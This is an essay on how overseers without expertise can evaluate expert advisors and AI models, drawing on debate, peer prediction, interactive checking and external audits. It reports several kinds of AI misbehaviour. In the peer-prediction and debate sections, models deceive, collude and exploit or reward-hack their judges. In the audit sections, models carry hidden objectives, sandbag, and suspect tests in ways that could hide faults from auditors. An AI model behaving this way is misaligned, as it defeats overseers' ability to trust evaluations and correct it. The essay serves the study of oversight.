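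The advisors and scorers might also collude. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of the same model, with one, two or three of them instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when there was one deceiver, but higher when there were two or three. A much smaller scorer still gave honest answers higher scores with two deceivers, but its results were mixed with three. In another test, with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, small scorers could still tell the honest models from the deceptive ones.

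These deceivers were each told to give false but convincing answers, and they couldn't plan a common lie. But five candidates who secretly work for the same solvent manufacturer could agree to approve the same false claims, and their answers would then predict each other very well. Larger and more varied groups should make this harder too, but the talk describes the remedies for collusion and private knowledge as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

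### Truth or a shared mistake

Peer prediction is better than a vote at recognising a correct minority. Suppose many school classes try the circle puzzle, and a few have learned how to solve it. The scorers know how answers vary between classes but not which answer is correct. If we pick two pupils from the same class, both say three 70% of the time, both say four 10% of the time, and one says three while the other says four 20% of the time. Overall, 80% of pupils say three and 20% say four.

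When one pupil says four, the chance that a classmate also says four is 50%, well above the overall 20%. This makes the answer informative, and pupils who give it score 0.22 on average. Those who say three score only 0.02, because the scorer already expected that answer. A pupil who has worked out that the answer is four but says three to fit in would score −0.19 on average. The method therefore rewards the minority for reporting what they think, whereas a majority vote would ignore them.

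But this calculation does not depend on four being correct. If a few teachers had taught their classes a wrong formula that gives five, the pupils who said five would earn the same scores. The method rewards them for sharing a source of information that others lack, whether or not that source is right.

The example of the 90% judge and the two identical 70% judges is worse for an overseer who wants to rank advisors. If whoever scores the judges knows how their answers are related, each copy scores about 0.75 per question, nearly all of it for predicting the other copy, while the 90% judge scores about 0.10. The first theorem still holds, since the 90% judge couldn't raise its score by lying, but it doesn't guarantee that better judges score higher. An overseer who hired the advisor with the highest score would hire one of the 70% judges.

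The theory cannot rank advisors when there are only two. By Bayes' rule, Alice's answer raises the probability of Bob's by the same factor as Bob's raises the probability of Alice's, so a scorer with consistent probabilities must give them equal scores. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, however, scores often separated an honest model from a deceptive one when there were only two. Something about how real language models assign probabilities must explain this, and nobody has shown that it will hold for other models.

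The overseer can do more about a shared mistake by changing the panel than by changing the scoring. Suppose seven of the eight candidates learned from the same outdated textbook, and the eighth checks its answers in a laboratory. Where the textbook is wrong, the seven will agree and predict each other well, so both Dawid and Skene's method and peer prediction will score them above the eighth. Adding a candidate that checks its answers in a different laboratory would give the overseer two answers that can agree for a reason other than the textbook.

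## Judging advisors by their arguments

The overseer can also ask the candidates for their reasons. Suppose two of the chemists disagree about whether a synthesis will work, and each explains why. Goldman distinguishes two ways a novice can learn from such an exchange.

In what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, a novice accepts an expert's conclusion because they find the premises credible and see that they support it. If one chemist points out that the other's recipe produces more grams of material than it uses, the novice can see the problem without knowing any chemistry. But the novice can't check most steps in an expert's argument, and usually can't judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, especially when the rival expert denies that it does.

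In indirect argumentative justification, the overseer draws a conclusion about the speakers. Suppose one chemist replies to every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never manages a reply. Goldman calls this pattern dialectical superiority. Even if the overseer can't tell whether the replies are correct, he thinks the pattern is some evidence that the first chemist knows more, because greater knowledge would explain it. The overseer then infers that this chemist is probably right. That inference also requires the chemist to be honest, since someone who knows a subject well can argue well for a false conclusion.

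### When polish imitates knowledge

Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that a convincing manner is least trustworthy where people pay a lot for it, as in adversarial court systems. Levy's well-prepared industry debater is an example.

Answering every objection in a debate is weaker evidence of expertise when impostors have been coached to do it. If experts do so in 80% of debates and uncoached impostors in 20%, then with no coaching, seeing a candidate do it multiplies the odds that the candidate is an expert by 4. If half of all impostors have been coached to do it as often as experts, the odds are multiplied by only 1.6, and if all of them have, the odds don't change.

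Language models are close to that last case. They reply to any objection within seconds and in fluent prose, even when they have no good answer. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants often abandoned correct answers and deferred to an assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation.

An overseer can still judge advisors by their arguments when polish can't explain the difference between the advisors. One way is to give both sides the same polish, for instance by having two copies of one model argue against each other. The overseer can also ignore style and count only replies that contain something checkable, such as a prediction that one flask will turn cloudy and another won't.

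### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, picks an answer. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

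Debate might help because an opponent can find mistakes that the judge would miss. Suppose a model defends a false claim about a chemical reaction with a 30-step argument that has one bad step. A novice judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 30 chance of picking the bad one, and may not recognise it. An opponent who knows chemistry can point to the bad step and explain the mistake in simpler terms. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, models trained to win debates will learn to avoid lying.

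When two copies of the same model debate, they know equally much, so a better performance has to be a sign that one answer is easier to defend, rather than a sign of greater expertise, as in the inference Goldman describes. The method fails if the opponent can't find the bad step in an argument, or if the judge is left with two contradictory technical statements and no way to choose between them.

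### Judges who haven't read the text

Early experiments made the judge a novice by hiding a text from them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, many of them from New York University's debate team, argued over questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose, which the software marked as genuine. In another format, consultancy, one person argued for a single answer, which was correct half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with AI debaters. The table shows how often judges chose the correct one of two answers.

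| Debaters | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge would probably like best. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, as we would expect if persuasiveness does less harm when both sides have it. The errors that Michael and colleagues examined are consistent with this. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater might have found. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which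 a better consultant would do more often. However, when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy.

Consultancy is easy to beat, because always believing the consultant makes a judge right only half the time. Believing an ordinary model that is right 90% of the time would give better results than any of the debates in the table.

A bigger problem for the chemistry overseer is that these judges lacked information but not skill. Khan and colleagues describe them as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. A genuine quotation from a story can settle a question for anyone who reads English, but the overseer could read every page of a chemistry journal and still not know which chemist was right.

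### Judges who lack the skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested gaps in information and gaps in skill separately. They gave AI judges nine sets of questions. Some sets relied on a text hidden from the judge, while others, such as maths, logic and science questions, let the judge see everything but used a weaker model as the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when there was a hidden text. Its advantage over unaided answers was small or absent when the judge lacked skill.

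Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. A judge who heard only a consultant accepted the consultant's answer about equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often. That is probably a good trade for someone labelling training data, because approving wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

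Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate closes the gap in skill between a judge and the model it assesses. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic argued for or against the solution. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from recognising incorrect solutions more often.

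In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. One of those judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A single message from the critic was as useful as a longer debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before relying on debate, but testing whether the critic is better than the unaided judge requires an answer key.

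Human judges pose a different problem because they often start with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% with debate, perhaps because they knew more about this heavily discussed subject.

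Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. There was no hidden text. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, from 51.3% before to 48.8% after.

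The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low for a choice between two answers. The percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, and random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. Of the judges who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate, 75% were right, but they were only about a quarter of the total. An overseer could use debate to label only the cases where judges are that confident.

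AI judges in the same study gained much less from debate. When they started without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. These judges could already answer many of the questions correctly, so their accuracy had further to fall than the people's.

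A judge may also become less reliable during training, as the model being graded learns which answers score well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Gemini model was trained on a weaker model's verdicts. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real performance suffered. With a critic, the judge remained accurate throughout training. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for this, even though extra rounds had not improved single verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. The protection isn't complete, since Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debaters trained on maths problems got better at maths but also learned to exploit the judge.

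### Checking an answer after seeing it

An overseer often knows a model's answer before starting to check it. This may lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with two-answer questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Its accuracy was 75%.

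In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. For half of them, GPT-4 also wrote a list of things to look up to test its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Neither group did better than someone who believed GPT-4 every time would have.

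Leaning towards an advisor who is usually right is sensible. It is more worrying that online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Suppose a wrong answer about contract law contains nine true statements and one false one. Someone who confirms the nine learns very little about whether the conclusion is right, because a right answer could contain the same nine.

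Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, although two others did very badly. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the answer helps, but an overseer could easily try it.

Reading arguments for both answers reduced the bias. In another experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with an older GPT model, and half of them first read the model's case for each of the two answers. Among those who read both cases, the conversation typically multiplied the odds they gave the model's preferred answer by 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. They were also right more often when the model was wrong, which fits Kenton and colleagues' results for AI judges. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this was not reliable evidence of an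 overall benefit.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model made people less accurate. But much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its users can. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their own disappointing results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

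### A conversation with a known error rate

The freelancers had no rule for how much a confirmed detail should count. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes one, based on a method from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and checks its replies. In the paper, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who may make mistakes.

Suppose a model has written a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, for example that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one of the J requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly performed check will find it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says. A false claim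 therefore passes with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. If the organiser performs a check correctly with probability at least c, the limit becomes

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser keeps a score for the evidence, starting at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of approving a false claim, and rejects it if a check fails or the time for checking runs out first. Questions that only ask for clarification don't affect the score.

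With this rule, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ. When the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most q̄. A pass multiplies the total by 1/q̄ and a failure sets it to zero, so the total can't grow on average. Because it also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, its chance of ever reaching 20, for example, is at most 1 in 20. The proof doesn't assume that the model is honest.

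The guarantee can require many checks. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. A correct schedule also has to pass all of them, which requires the model to reply adequately and the organiser to make no mistake in every round. The chances of this multiply across rounds, so at 90% per round, the guaranteed chance of passing all 332 is practically zero. If each check could catch a false claim half the time, six passes would be enough.

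Follow-up questions can invalidate the bound because q has to hold after every possible conversation. Suppose the only conflict is between Lee's two sessions. The model's replies keep mentioning room bookings, so the organiser checks the rooms. Every check passes and adds to the total, although none could have found the conflict. The model can cause this without saying anything false, just by influencing what the organiser checks next.

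The proposed fix is to keep some checks random. In each round, the organiser picks a check at random from the full list with fixed probability λ, and otherwise follows up whatever seems suspicious. If a random check finds a false claim with probability at least ρ, then q = 1 − λρ, even if the follow-up questions never find anything. With λ = 0.5, the schedule would need about twice as many passed checks as before.

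Nobody has yet tested the method on people. In simulations that left out the random checks and the acceptance rule, one model defended its answers while a weaker one questioned it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, the answers Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones, perhaps because it didn't know enough to ask useful questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5 on the same exam, accepted 37% of the wrong first answers unchanged and 73% of the right ones.

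The chemistry overseer could use the formal method only for claims that break down into a complete list of checkable requirements. Anyone can count the atoms on both sides of a reaction equation, but a balanced equation can still describe a reaction that doesn't happen. Someone who knows chemistry would have to write the list and make sure every wrong answer fails at least one item on it.

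## Credentials and prior audits

An overseer who can't judge the eight candidates might ask someone who knows chemistry, such as a retired professor, to read fifty answers from each and recommend one. The professor would then be a meta-expert, and the overseer would have to judge the professor instead of the candidates. If the overseer trusts the professor because of a university post, the overseer also needs a reason to trust the university's appointments.

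In Goldman's account, established authorities give credentials to trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the claims that those authorities consider fundamental. A chemistry degree is therefore evidence that its holder largely agrees with the examiners. That is useful if the examiners are right, but if they hold a mistaken doctrine, they will certify the people who have learned it best. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's *House of Cards* (1994), a critique of the mental health profession, as evidence that a profession can have many credentialed members whose expertise is very doubtful.

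### Where the vouching starts

Goldman ends the regress of experts vouching for experts by checking predictions against outcomes. A chemist who has correctly predicted which solutions will turn cloudy doesn't need anyone else's recommendation, and can then vouch for former students and colleagues.

A good chemist may still be bad at recognising other good chemists. Goldman admits in a footnote that some experts are better teachers than others, or stricter about whom they certify. The overseer can test separately how well a verified chemist judges others. For example, an overseer who already has the track records of ten people could ask the chemist to pick the best three without seeing those records. A random guess would be right one time in 120.

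Experts who vouch for each other may also share their mistakes, so a recommendation is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who didn't get their opinions from the candidate. Huang quotes the philosopher David Coady's view that experts who work closely together can usually recognise other experts, and she notes that one directory ranks lawyers by how often other lawyers recommend them. But in her simulation, the community often came to respect the wrong people, and an outsider who relied on its opinion would make the same mistake.

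### Losses along a chain

If each person in a chain vouches for a real expert 95% of the time, the chance that all n people do so is 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for five people and 60% for ten.

These are also the chances of ending up with a real expert if people who aren't experts only ever recommend others like themselves, as a school of cranks might. People who are merely ignorant do less damage. Suppose they recommend someone at random from a pool in which half are real experts. If the chance that one person in the chain is an expert is g, the chance for the next person is

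0.95g + 0.5(1 − g)

This falls to about 91% after five links and then hardly changes, because an ignorant person sometimes recommends an expert by luck. A long chain is therefore much more dangerous when bad advisors protect each other than when they are only incompetent.

An overseer who has direct evidence about someone late in a chain of recommendations doesn't need to rely on the earlier links. For example, if the overseer checks the fifth person's predictions against outcomes, it no longer matters how the first four came to recommend that person.

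### What an audit of a model covers

In an audit, a third party examines an advisor, and the overseer relies on the result. The auditor is a kind of meta-expert, and in AI audits the auditor often relies on others in turn. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Trusting the result therefore means trusting both METR's judgment and Anthropic's scores.

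The result applies to one version of the model, one group of skills and about two weeks of testing. A clinic considering the same model for drug doses learns very little from it, since the tests concerned AI research. A successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out ten weeks later. An old audit may still be a good guide if the two versions are similar, but judging whether they are takes expertise too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, explicitly limits its assessment to the period from 16 February to 16 March.

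A good test result can become inadequate when the stakes rise, even if the model hasn't changed. If a model makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 test cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a clinic that asks ten questions a day could get up to one serious mistake a month, and a service that answers a million questions a day could make 3,000 a day.

An audit's timing also limits what it can find. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses harm a model might do earlier, while the company is using it internally, and risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use of the model. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator,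 one that works inside an AI company, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But readers don't need to trust Apollo to see that a test in the week before release can't observe what a model did months earlier.

### Testing auditors with planted faults

An overseer can test auditors in much the same way as labellers, using cases with known answers. Researchers train a fault into a model and then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

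*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim. The researchers gave a model invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model began to exploit others it had only read about, so it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, did not.

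The one team that failed had the least access, which fits the idea that auditors need deep access, but four teams are too few to establish it. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the one failing team was the team with the least access. The successful teams also had training data containing documents that described the flaws the model exploited, an advantage real auditors may lack.

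Later work replaced the human auditors with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that an agent identified the same model's hidden aim in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalties, and doesn't admit to it when asked. Behaviours learned from invented documents were easier to find than those learned from examples of the bad behaviour. Extra training against confessing made the behaviours even harder to find.

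An auditor's success rate therefore depends on how researchers planted the faults. Real faults arise by accident, and nobody knows which planted ones they most resemble. Researchers can also plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. Auditors in these games know there is probably something to find, so they may search harder than they would in an ordinary audit.

Auditing games in which every model has a fault also can't measure false alarms. An auditor who reports a fault in every model would win most auditing games but would be no use to an overseer who has to choose a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed models that deliberately underperformed with models that didn't, and the auditors couldn't reliably tell them apart.

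Auditors can also look for faults that nobody planted. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. This is better evidence that auditors can find real faults, but it doesn't show how many they missed. Two auditors can estimate that number by working separately and comparing their findings. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, including six that the first also found. The second auditor has then found half of the faults that the first found. If the second auditor also found half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total, including about four that neither found. The estimate will be too low if both auditors overlook the same kinds of fault.

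### How much a second and third auditor add

Suppose three auditors each miss 30% of serious faults. If they miss faults independently, all three will miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of them. If they use identical methods and so miss the same faults, all three will miss 30%.

Most groups of auditors probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each of the three auditors misses 30% of all faults, 10% of faults are invisible to anyone who can only send prompts, and the auditors are independent on the rest. Each then misses about 22% of the visible faults. Together they miss 11% of all faults, and a hundred more auditors with the same access could not bring that below 10%. An overseer who can pay for only one more audit should therefore look for one with a different kind of access.

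These rates also determine how reassuring a clean report should be. If one model in ten has a serious fault and auditors never raise false alarms, a clean report from one auditor reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to 3.2%. Clean reports from three independent auditors reduce it to 0.3%, but clean reports from three identical auditors leave it at 3.2%.

### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same during an audit as it does otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

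Good behaviour in the tests is much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. The suspicion itself isn't evidence that the model was behaving badly, since an honest model that is good at recognising artificial situations would notice the tests too. But suppose a model has a hidden fault and suppresses it whenever it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 96% of the cases in a 500-case audit, the fault could appear in only about 20. Five hundred clean cases would normally limit the failure rate to about 0.6%, but 20 clean cases limit it only to about 14%. Even that may be too optimistic, because those 20 cases may not be typical, and a model might suspect a test without the auditor being able to tell.

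The audit's reliability depends mostly on how often the same model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so as often as during the audit, it would suppress the fault there too, and the audit would be a fair guide to its behaviour. The danger comes from the difference between the two rates, which auditors can't measure without records of real use. This strengthens the case for letting them work inside the company, where they may be able to see such records.

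### Who pays, who publishes and who can redact

Auditors can also mislead the overseer. Goldman points out that someone who regularly testifies for the defence in a certain type of lawsuit has a financial reason to testify strongly in the next one, because future work depends on it. An auditor hired by the company it examines is in a similar position.

Anthropic has acknowledged this problem. In September 2026, it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, testing its newest models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says that pooled or government money would be better.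 Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so a harsh report could damage its relationship with Anthropic both as a major customer and as a paid evaluator.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do the work. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that an evaluator with so few staff, whose authority Anthropic can revoke, can't restrain the company. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies,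 and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic does. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor that wanted only to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have published either statement. Neither review called for Anthropic to withdraw a model, though, so they don't show what METR would do if a negative report would cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

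An auditor's right to publish matters as much as its funding. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can, however, require redactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers.

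Redactions like these prevent outside experts from checking whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, so they have to trust the audit as they would a credential. METR was at least free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. If an auditor lacks that right, the company could remove only the unfavourable evidence and mislead readers.

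Access to private information can still help readers who never see it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone with only the public version would have had no reason to question that version's claim.

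OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. This adds a step to the chain of checks, because Transluce assesses the tests that OpenAI runs on its models.

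Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), although he considers the four assessors credible and the investigations valuable. A narrow audit can be sound within its limits, but people may treat it as approval of the whole company.

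Even an auditor with full access and no conflict of interest may have little to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of AI loss-of-control risk is too immature for companies to make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a certain test before release, but deciding whether the result means the risk is low takes judgment. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that more people can examine that judgment.

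### Cryptographers vouching to everyone else

A recent case in cryptography shows how far an outsider can rely on vouching. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data from quantum computers. The main result was a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Suppose a bank's head of security, who isn't a cryptographer, has to decide whether two lattice-based US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are still safe to adopt.

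The proofs had passed the checker Lean, so nobody had to trust Claude or Anthropic about whether they were correct. But a correct theorem about some lattice problems doesn't establish whether an attacker could break a particular standard. To find that out, the bank needs people who understand how the problems in the theorem relate to the ones that protect its data.

In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack doesn't break either standard. The group also expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On December 3, the US standards agency NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident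 in its standards.

NIST chose these standards, so it has a reason to defend them, but it would also suffer badly if it reassured the public and was wrong. The panel's opinion is more persuasive because it includes an unwelcome forecast, which an assessor trying only to calm people would probably have left out. The two assessments aren't fully independent, since both concern the same papers and come from a field whose members read each other's work. Still, the head of security can take them as a good reason to continue with the move without having to understand the algorithm. If someone publishes a stronger attack, as the panel expects, the bank will need a new assessment.

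## Questions on which no answer ever comes back

If the cryptographers were wrong about ML-KEM, the bank will probably find out when somebody publishes a working attack. But no event will ever show whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments, however long philosophers argue about it.

Some answers come too late to help. An engineer who promises that a nuclear waste site will stay sealed for 10,000 years can't point to a record of earlier promises that held. Other questions stay in dispute after the event, such as how many deaths the 2008 recession caused or prevented.

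The most awkward question for people who oversee AI is whether a safety method that works on today's models will still work on much more capable ones. Developers could find out by building such a model and relying on the method, but if it failed, they might not get a second try.

### Fields that only insiders can judge

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to recognise its experts. Such a field has no test whose result outsiders can read, and no link to another field that has one. Particle physics is not an island, because although outsiders can't judge a particle physicist's work directly, nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor runs. Nguyen thinks that morality and aesthetics are probably islands, and perhaps philosophy too.

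A new tool can give outsiders a way to test experts' work in a field where they had none before. Nguyen suggests number theory as a field without such a test, because he can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. He can now use Lean to check a proof if it is written formally, but nobody has built a comparable tool for ethics.

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral advice is useless because people who lack moral expertise can't identify a moral expert, and people who have it don't need one. Plato's *Charmides* contains a similar argument. Nguyen replies that most people who want moral advice are somewhere in between. He imagines a friend who reaches in moments conclusions that take him a month, and an academic advisor whose arguments keep making his earlier views look naive. He can reasonably rank both above himself, even though he uses his own judgment to do it.

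A partial expert can also get help with a blind spot. Someone whose moral judgment is generally good, but who keeps making jokes that turn out to be racially offensive, can defer on that subject to a friend who shows good judgment on all other moral questions. This works only if good judgment in one part of morality carries over to another, which Nguyen finds plausible.

None of this produces a credential that everyone accepts. People with different moral standards will choose different experts, so they can't settle their dispute by asking the experts. Nguyen thinks this problem can't be overcome in subjects where it takes expertise to recognize an expert. An AI company could train a model on the judgments of philosophers it considers wise, but it would have no neutral way to convince people who think those philosophers are fools.

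### How bad standards get worse

The same reliance on one's own judgment can make a person's standards worse, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Nguyen describes a "runaway echo chamber", in which people use their own standards to choose advisors, rely on those advisors to correct their standards, and have no independent check on either. For example, racists choose more fanatical racists as advisors. Free-market economists count agreement from other free-market economists as support and dismiss Marxists, and Marxists do the reverse.

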